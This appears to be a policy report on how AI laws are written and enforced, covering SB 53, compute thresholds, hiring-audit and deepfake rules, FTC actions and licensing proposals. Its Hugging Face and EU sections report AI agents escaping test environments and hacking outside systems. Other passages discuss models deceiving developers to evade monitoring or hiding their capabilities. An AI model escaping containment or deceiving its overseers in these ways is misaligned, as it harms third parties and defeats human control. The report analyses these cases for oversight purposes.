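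All three state laws also impose duties on smaller developers without a matching fine. A developer whose model passes the computing threshold but whose revenue is $500 million or less must still report incidents, publish basic facts about its models and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clauses mention only large frontier developers. An attorney general might be able to enforce these duties through a broader statute, such as California's Unfair Competition Law.

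The Illinois audit adds a check by someone outside the company, who will see the unredacted documents. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law and assess its internal controls. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, though the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The audit still mostly measures the developer against its own framework, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework could pass.

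New York instead authorized its new office to write rules, including further reporting requirements. These rules could make disclosures more specific over time, but the statute doesn't clearly allow the office to set a maximum level of risk.

### Why the laws count computation, and what the count misses

A training run of 10^26 operations would take roughly 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about three months, assuming they run at 40 per cent of their top speed. Few companies can afford that, and larger runs have generally produced more capable models. A company can work out how many operations a run will take before it starts. From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

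A trigger based on a model's dangerous capabilities would be closer to what legislators care about, but tests can establish those capabilities only during or after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that it would give developers a reason not to run the tests, since a worrying result would bring them under the law.

They also argue that a threshold based on training computation leaves out the computation a model uses to answer each question, even though recent models perform better when they use more of it. Such a threshold also doesn't account for dozens of small models that, working together, could be as dangerous as one large model. And as computing gets cheaper, the threshold will cover more and more ordinary models, which could distract regulators from the most dangerous ones.

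The amount of computation used to train a model is itself open to dispute. Developers use existing models to generate training data for new ones, and they restart runs that fail partway through. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the computation used to generate the data, or to repeat part of a run, should count. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two ways of adjusting a model after its initial training, but like the New York and Illinois laws, it doesn't mention generated data or restarted runs. Officials in different states could therefore reach different totals for the same model, and companies would have an incentive to choose whichever method kept them below the threshold.

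Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a trigger based on the company, and suggest, as an example, spending more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and development. They compare AI companies to banks, whose rules often depend on their size. They think AI is more like a financial product, which can go from safe to risky overnight if a bank's procedures fail, than like a drug, which doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Some dangers also have little to do with any particular model. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor for accidents. Legislators can also follow spending more easily than technical change, so they should have to update the trigger less often.

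SB 53 partly follows this approach. It uses computation to identify frontier developers and revenue to decide which of them need a framework, and much of that framework concerns the company's security and management. But revenue is a poor substitute for research spending. A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars from investors but sold almost nothing would not need a framework under SB 53, although the research-spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would cover it.

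Their own trigger also has weaknesses. It applies to research aimed at models with abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", a phrase lawyers could dispute at least as much as restarted training runs. The trigger would also miss a small company that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model, which was part of Newsom's objection to SB 1047. The California legislature accepted this risk for now in SB 53, acknowledging in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

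### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over whether a company had followed its own framework came about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards the framework requires at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

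The two sides disagree about when the framework requires these safeguards. The Midas Project thinks a high cyber risk rating is enough to require them. OpenAI says they are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. That phrase comes from the safety report OpenAI published with the model. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had used the report to clarify what it meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

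Even under OpenAI's reading, someone would still have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said the model did not, citing substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI was therefore interpreting both its own rule and the evidence about whether the rule applied.

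SB 53 doesn't specify how courts should interpret an unclear framework. In contract disputes, courts often interpret ambiguous wording against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project's reading. But when the government seeks a penalty, courts may give the defendant the benefit of the doubt, because people should be able to know what the law forbids. That argument seems weaker here because OpenAI wrote the ambiguous wording itself.

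SB 53, as passed by the California Legislature, excuses a false statement about a framework if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but contains no such excuse for failing to comply with the framework. An honest and reasonable misreading of its framework could therefore protect OpenAI from a charge of misleading the public, but not necessarily from a charge of breaking its own rules, though a court might reduce the penalty.

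OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by changing its framework. SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't forbid changes that weaken a safeguard, and it doesn't require the developer to publish a change before releasing a model. On the Midas Project's reading, revising one passage might have made the release lawful. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

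The earlier bill, SB 1047, required a developer to state the requirements of its safety plan objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. SB 53 has no equivalent, so a company that makes precise promises takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. If developers make their frameworks vaguer in response, the public could end up with less useful documents than the voluntary ones the law replaced.

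California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has taken no public action over the release. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and could not confirm or deny an investigation. The office was also still developing its expertise. Reuters reported in *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) that Bonta was setting up an AI accountability programme that same month. The lack of public action is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI broke the law.

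A self-written standard can probably bind a company when it makes a specific promise that outsiders can check, such as publishing the results of an outside test before each release. The promise in this case was not specific, and outsiders could not check whether the company had kept it. Still, the Midas Project was able to use published documents to allege, within days, a breach of a state law that California did not have before January.

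### The Hugging Face investigations

An OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed another weakness in SB 53, its definition of an incident developers must report. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice the hacking until well after others had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI.

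SB 53 lists four kinds of *critical safety incident*. Two of them, theft of model weights and loss of control over a model, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A third is harm that reaches the law's catastrophic-risk threshold. None of these seems to cover a break-in that hurt nobody physically.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. A state lawyer could argue that the agent's escape qualifies, but would have to prove that the agent deceived OpenAI and didn't merely use a technical exploit. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion applies because it was running a hacking test, although such a test isn't necessarily designed to make a model deceive its developer. SB 53 therefore quite possibly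 did not require a report of one of the most serious AI incidents so far.

Even when the duty applies, the 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72-hour deadline also depends on what the developer knows. A company that monitors its agents badly may therefore have longer to report than one that monitors them well. The draft federal bill would not require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The EU code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, already asks companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not anyone was hurt.

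The framework duty gives California another way to use SB 53. A large developer's framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around its overseers. If OpenAI promised containment measures and then failed to apply them, it would violate the law even if nobody was injured. As with GPT-5.3-Codex, the case would depend on how specific the promise was.

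State officials have mostly used older powers. In early August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama, one of the 15, issued a subpoena later that month, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). By then, OpenAI had said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. The timing makes it hard to tell whether the officials' letter, embarrassment or the company's own concern about safety influenced that decision most.

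California attorney general Rob Bonta opened the state's investigation of OpenAI by early September. He already had some leverage, because in 2025 he had allowed the company to restructure in return for binding security commitments. These included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. The commitments resemble a safety framework, but OpenAI negotiated them with the state and can't change them just by publishing a new version. California's later suit doesn't have to meet the catastrophic-risk threshold, because it relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law, which have no such threshold.

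No state has publicly collected a penalty under a frontier-safety statute. Only one of the three statutes, California's, has taken effect so far, and it is less than a year old, so the lack of penalties is weak evidence of how the laws will work over time.

### The European Commission and the research exemption

The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face break-in. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other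 systems.

The Next Web reports that some lawyers argue the AI Act exempts this conduct as research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI systems or models before a company puts them on the market or into service. On this argument, the exemption would still apply if an agent escaped during a test of an unreleased model. The exemption is meant to let companies experiment without meeting all the requirements for a finished product.

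The Commission has two plausible replies. The first is that, under the same article, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's computers were part of the real world. This reply may fail because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI can say that it planned a closed test and that the agent's escape was an accident.

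The other reply relies on the duties attached to systemic-risk models. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission took the view that a model's life cycle begins with its main training run and includes later development by the same company. A provider that sells a model in Europe would then have to manage its risks before release as well as after. This would help most if the escaped agents ran on models that the companies had already released or later released. It would help much less with a purely experimental model that never reached the market. The guidelines also don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which ultimately decides what the exemption means.

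If the companies' argument succeeds, the EU will have the largest fines of the four regimes but little power over unreleased models. California's law has much smaller fines, but it has no general exemption for company research and expressly covers models that a developer uses only internally.

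## How rules against present harms work and how well they are enforced

Regulators of present harms have advantages that enforcers of frontier-safety laws lack, because people who have already been hurt can complain and past decisions leave records. Even so, only some rules on hiring software or sexual deepfakes are easy to write and enforce. New York City has barely enforced its law on hiring tools since it took effect in July 2023, and Colorado repealed its law against algorithmic discrimination before it took effect.

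The table breaks three US rules into the five parts of an enforceable rule. Local Law 144 is New York City's law on hiring tools, the Take It Down Act deals with intimate images, and section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act is a general consumer-protection law that long predates modern AI.

| Part | Local Law 144 | Take It Down Act (platform duties) | Section 5 of the FTC Act |
|---|---|---|---|
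| Duty-holder | Employers and employment agencies | Websites and apps that host users' content | Most businesses |
| Trigger | Use of software that "substantially" assists or replaces a person's decision on hiring or promotion | A valid removal request | A practice that affects consumers |
| Standard | A yearly independent bias audit, a published summary and notice to candidates | Remove the image and its duplicates within 48 hours | No unfair or deceptive practices |
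| Proof | No audit or notice, plus evidence that the law covers the tool | The times of the request and the removal | A misleading claim that matters to consumers, or a substantial injury, actual or likely |
| Sanction and enforcer | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day; a city department | Up to $53,088 per violation; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Orders to stop, usually without a fine for a first violation; the FTC |

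### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Under Local Law 144, an auditor compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the *impact ratio* for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US officials generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

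Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool scored 0.3 would comply by publishing that number, although other laws might forbid the tool. California's SB 53 similarly sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers about five months after New York City's law on automated hiring tools took effect, and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers couldn't conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. Under the city's rules, it applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. The paper uses the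 term "null compliance" to mean that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether there has been a violation.

Employers also have a reason not to find out how their tools perform. At $1,500 a day, the penalties for a year without an audit total at most $547,500, while an audit that shows a low ratio could help plaintiffs win much more in a discrimination suit. Ball and Ramakrishnan worried that frontier developers might avoid capability tests for a similar reason.

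The published audits are often uninformative. Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 they could find up to November 2024, and these came from only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. Just over half contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a reader often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Some auditors used invented test data, including scores from a random-number generator.

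In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated what would happen if all these applicants belonged to one group. Suppose that in the example above the tool had also assessed 50 people of unknown sex. If all were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or 0.27. If it selected them all, the rate would be 90/150, or 0.6. With the men's rate unchanged, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. In the real audits that disclosed how much data was missing, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme. The share was 28 per cent when they assumed that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

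New York State's comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, whereas the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Because all 32 companies had published audits, this review could not catch an employer that had published nothing.

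The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Complaints seem a weak basis for enforcement, because most test complaints were misdirected and applicants rarely know what software rejected them. The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells the audits the law requires and would gain from stricter enforcement. They report that the law allows the department to look for violations on its own initiative, but Wright and colleagues wrote that it gives the department no power to investigate proactively.

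Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city has given the department more money, more staff and a new data-analysis division. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the FTC and has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. More staff won't settle which tools the law covers, but the department wrote the rules defining "substantially" and could tighten them.

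### Colorado's reasonable-care duty

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers of "high-risk" AI systems, and the companies using them, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Legislators postponed its start date from February to June 2026. Governor Jared Polis then signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

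Colorado's duty of reasonable care could draw on far more experience than the one in SB 1047, but people disagree about what counts as fair. Suppose a lender's software assesses two groups of 100 applicants each. In the first group, 50 people would repay a loan, and in the second, 20 would. In both groups, the software approves 80 per cent of those who would repay and 20 per cent of those who wouldn't, so it approves 50 people from the first group (40 + 10) and 32 from the second (16 + 16).

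The software makes errors at the same rate in each group, which is one definition of fairness. But the impact ratio is 32/50, or 0.64, so the software fails the four-fifths rule. And 80 per cent of the approved applicants in the first group would repay, compared with 50 per cent in the second, so approval is a weaker sign of repayment in the second group. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that some common definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, unless predictions are perfect or the predicted outcome is equally common in each group. Gathering more data wouldn't remove that conflict. Someone has to choose a definition, and a duty of reasonable care leaves the choice to a court.

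Legislators also had to decide which company would be responsible. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), draft text that Polis released in March would have made the developer liable for discriminatory results if a customer used the tool as designed, and the customer liable if it altered the tool or used it in a way the developer didn't intend. Workday and its customers could argue for years about which case applies to a hiring tool that each employer configures.

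The law also faced a court challenge. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado in April 2026, arguing that the duty would make developers change their models' outputs to suit viewpoints the state preferred, according to the National Law Review. The US Justice Department intervened two weeks later, the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under a December 2025 executive order. No court has ruled on xAI's argument. The argument seems stronger for a chatbot's answers than for a score that ranks loan applicants, but the 2024 act didn't clearly separate the two.

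Colorado's replacement for its AI Act drops the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Companies must instead give notice when automated technology materially influences a consequential decision, and provide further information to people who are turned down. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. If each defective notice counts as a violation, a company that sent 1,000 of them could owe up to $20 million.

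The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. According to StateScoop, Attorney General Philip Weiser said in a joint court filing with xAI that he did not intend to enforce the 2024 act or any replacement until his office had finished writing rules. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) paused the deadlines in the case and gave xAI 28 days after the final rules to ask for an injunction. Colorado has moved from requiring reasonable care to requiring disclosure, much as California did between SB 1047 and SB 53, even though algorithmic discrimination is a present harm.

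### Companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. They must also maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York has had a similar law since November 2025, and its attorney general enforces it with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

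A court can easily check whether a company had a protocol or sent the reminders, but will have much more trouble deciding whether the protocol was good enough or whether a better one would have saved a particular user. It may also be unclear whether the rules cover a product. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but some people rely on it for companionship, and OpenAI could dispute that it is a companion chatbot.

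On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or certain other dangers. Newsom thought it might in effect ban children from using such products at all. Like SB 1047, AB 1064 would have made companies judge what their models might do, and Newsom again preferred a law that requires particular procedures.

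Families suing over deaths have relied mostly on older product-liability and negligence law. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI's maker in January 2026 under a state consumer-protection law. The company filed for bankruptcy in October. States can usually continue such suits after a bankruptcy filing, but they have to wait with the other creditors to collect any money.

### Intimate images

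The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, is much simpler to apply. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated. Platforms must also let people request removal. After a valid request, they have 48 hours to take down the image and any duplicates, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC can compare the time of the request with the time of removal, so it doesn't have to determine who made the image or how. The person in the image also has a strong reason to report a platform that ignores the request, and the FTC (2026) has set up a website for such complaints.

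The FTC began enforcing the platform duties on 19 May 2026. It has since sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer AI image-manipulation tools and appeared to have no proper removal process, according to GRC Report's *FTC Escalates Take It Down Enforcement With New Warnings*. Under the agency's template letter, recipients have 48 hours to contact it about a plan to comply. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, by NCOSE, a US group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, also reports the first seizures of website domains. These are early steps, and a warning letter doesn't establish that a company broke the law.

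The precision has drawbacks. An image can spread a long way in 48 hours, and the removal duty doesn't stop anyone making another. A company whose tool sends an image only to the user who ordered it might argue that the tool isn't a platform for users' content. Civil-liberties groups worry that platforms will remove too much. The Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith and gives the person who posted it no right of appeal, so a platform's safest response to a dubious request is to comply.

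### How the FTC can reach safety failures

The FTC has for years used Section 5 of the FTC Act against AI products, although the section doesn't mention AI. Under Section 5, a practice is *deceptive* if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is *unfair* if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. In 2023, the FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had unfairly used facial-recognition software that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

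In October 2026, the FTC subpoenaed the frontier developers OpenAI and Anthropic over recent safety incidents, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. The subpoenas were sent on 14 October and are each more than 50 pages long, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). They cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

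A consumer-protection agency can investigate these incidents because an AI agent that can escape from its test environment might expose customers' data now, as well as do something catastrophic one day. If the company had told customers that its agents were securely contained, that statement could be deceptive even if nobody was hurt. The FTC would have to prove what the company said, that it was misleading and that it mattered to consumers, but not how likely a catastrophe was.

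An FTC order can also turn a general statute into specific duties. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, but it can fine one for violating an earlier order, and these orders typically last 20 years. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle allegations that it had violated a 2012 privacy order. An order requiring a frontier developer to isolate its agents in a specific way during tests would be more demanding than a framework the developer could rewrite.

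Courts have limited how far this can go. In 2018, a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a "reasonable" data-security programme, because the order was too vague to enforce. An order to develop AI "safely" would probably fail for the same reason. At an earlier stage of that case, the court said that a low-probability injury isn't "likely", so a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe would be a weak basis for an unfairness claim, however many people might die.

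In 2024, the FTC imposed an order on Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew the order, having concluded that the tool's potential for misuse wasn't enough to show a violation. A developer could cite that decision if the agency objected to how others might misuse its model. The decision would help less if the agency alleged that the developer had lost control of its own agents or misled customers about them.

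### The EU's delay to its high-risk rules

The EU has postponed most of its rules on present harms while keeping its frontier rules on schedule. The AI Act classes AI used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement as *high-risk*, and its duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the duties for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

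Danish Standards explains that legislators wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the duties began. High-risk AI ranges from exam marking to credit scoring, and "appropriate" accuracy or human oversight may differ for each use. The Commission had far fewer companies to consider when it commissioned a code of practice for the most capable models. The number and variety of uses can therefore delay a rule against present harms, even when the harms are familiar.

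The amending law also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, this narrow ban took effect on 2 December 2026, a year before the first of the postponed duties.

### Obstacles that only future risks create

Vague wording, poor detection and industry opposition have weakened rules against both present harms and future catastrophic risks, so these problems don't arise simply because a harm lies in the future. A New York employer decides whether its hiring tool "substantially" assists a decision, much as OpenAI decided whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. In both cases, the enforcer depends on information held by the company it regulates. xAI's free-speech argument against a discrimination law could also be used against a catastrophic-risk law that restricted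 a model's output.

However, regulators can learn more from enforcing rules against present harms than from enforcing rules against catastrophic risks. If New York City collected every bias audit and required complete data, it could see within a year or two whether impact ratios were improving. California could enforce SB 53 perfectly for a decade and still not know whether it had reduced the chance of a catastrophe. Officials can also repair a rule against a present harm after repeated failures, whereas the first obvious failure of a catastrophic-risk rule might be the catastrophe itself. The comptroller found New York's misrouted calls after two years, and the city can still fix the problem.

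Future harms also have no victims yet who could report them. The Take It Down Act is relatively easy to enforce because the injured person starts the process and knows whether the platform has complied. To make up for the lack of victims, SB 53 protects whistleblowers and lets members of the public report safety incidents to the state. But the public will usually learn of an incident only after it has spread beyond the company, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

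## Licensing: no release without permission

Under a licensing system, a company must get permission before it releases a model, so the regulator doesn't have to wait for someone to be hurt and complain. The regulator refuses a license if the applicant can't show that the model is safe enough, and doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous. This makes licensing the most direct answer to harms that have not happened, but it depends heavily on good evidence. A regulator who can't tell safe models from dangerous ones will block useful products, approve dangerous ones, or both.

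### What counts as a licence

Politicians sometimes use the word "licence" for weaker duties, but under a real licensing rule, a company that files its papers cannot release its AI system if the government never replies.

| Duty | What the company does | Can it go ahead if the government never replies? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Puts its name and basic facts on an official list | Yes |
| Notification | Tells the government about a particular model or event | Yes, sometimes after a waiting period |
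| Audit | Lets an outsider check its conduct against a standard | Yes, unless another rule makes release depend on the result |
| Licence | Applies with evidence and waits for approval | No |

The EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the computing threshold for systemic risk, but the provider doesn't need the Commission's consent to continue. Illinois requires audits, but a bad audit doesn't by itself block a release.

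China has something close to a licence. Since 2023 it has required companies offering generative AI to the public to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms, and in practice they can't launch until officials accept the filing. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, a Chinese technical standard from 2024, requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. Such a pass mark is possible because the test covers matters such as banned political content and discrimination, which an examiner can recognise in an answer. Nobody has a comparable pass mark for the chance that a model will help to cause a catastrophe.

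### What to license, when, and on what evidence

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the making of a frontier model into three stages: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. A government could license each one. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers.

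The regulator has different evidence at each stage. Data centres are large and hard to hide, but inspecting one reveals little about what a model will be able to do. Before training, there is no model to test, so the regulator must judge the developer's plans and security. A finished model can be tested, but by then the developer may have spent billions of dollars on it and will press hard for approval. A government could also license the company as a whole, as it does with banks. This would fit Ball and Ramakrishnan's view that many dangers come from a developer's procedures, but a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model.

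Licensing only deployment would miss risks that arise before a model's release. Anderljung and colleagues point out that thieves can steal an unreleased model, and that developers use models internally and try them out on small groups first. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a deployment licence alone would not have covered it. Anderljung and colleagues cite two US precedents for licensing development. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens must register, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

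The conditions can concern procedures, such as whether the developer ran the required tests and protected the model's weights, or results, such as whether the model is safe. Smith wants both. Procedures are easier to check, but a licence that depends only on them has the same weakness as SB 53, since a developer could do everything required and still release something dangerous.

US federal law generally requires an agency to give a licence-holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem before revoking its licence, with exceptions for wilful violations and threats to public safety. If a company runs a model on its own servers, it can switch the model off, though this would disrupt customers who rely on it. If the company has published the weights, revoking the licence may stop it from distributing more copies but won't remove those already downloaded. A regulator should therefore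 demand more evidence before approving the release of weights than before approving a hosted service.

### From the 2023 proposals to the 2026 bills

In 2023 Sam Altman asked Congress for an agency that would license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* reports that Microsoft's president soon took a similar position. It argues that licensing alone is not enough, especially if it covers only the largest efforts.

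Anderljung and colleagues proposed requiring a licence to deploy frontier models widely, and possibly another to develop them. They were more cautious than many who cite them, and thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of a high enough chance of large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation seem inadequate. They wrote that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They wanted governments to invest first in standards, tests and expert staff.

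In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for legislation under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Applicants would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment and reporting incidents. The framework used licensing to address both catastrophic risks and present harms.

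In October 2023, two advocacy groups, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, argued in an open letter titled *AI Licensing for a Better Future: On Addressing Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats* that licensing could address both. The idea is attractive because one application could require tests for both discrimination and help with weapons. But many present harms depend on how a customer uses a model. A regulator licensing a general-purpose model wouldn't see how an employer had set up its hiring software, and licensing every employer's setup would mean processing a vast number of applications. The letter's approach seems better suited to harms that a developer can prevent in the model itself, such as generating sexual images of real people, than to discrimination in hiring.

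Two years later, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require testing but not a licence. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would make developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. However, the bill sets no safety standard that a model must meet, so a developer that complied could release its model even if the official report described it as extremely dangerous.

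The bill instead defers a decision on licensing until there is more evidence. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. The programme would also develop options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation. The incidents it would study include loss of control and some slower harms, such as the erosion of civil liberties and of healthy labour markets. The bill looks like a retreat from the 2023 framework, but the programme would supply some of the knowledge a licensing agency would need.

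The bill has made little progress. In September 2026 its sponsors pressed congressional leaders for a vote, citing swarms of rogue agents (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November election. In the Senate, the bill had gone to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, was negotiating a separate AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported late that month that those talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the election either. The evaluation programme may still survive in another bill, since a draft from Senator Blackburn's office contains sections with the same headings.

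ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* is the most demanding of these proposals. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, wants an independent US agency to issue three kinds of licence:

- A training licence for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Applicants would need detailed plans for reducing risk and shutting the system down.
- A compute licence for data centres and cloud providers with more than 10^17 operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.
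- An application licence for developers building on a licensed model. They would have to declare its purpose and sector, and approval would be automatic if the product closely resembled one already licensed.

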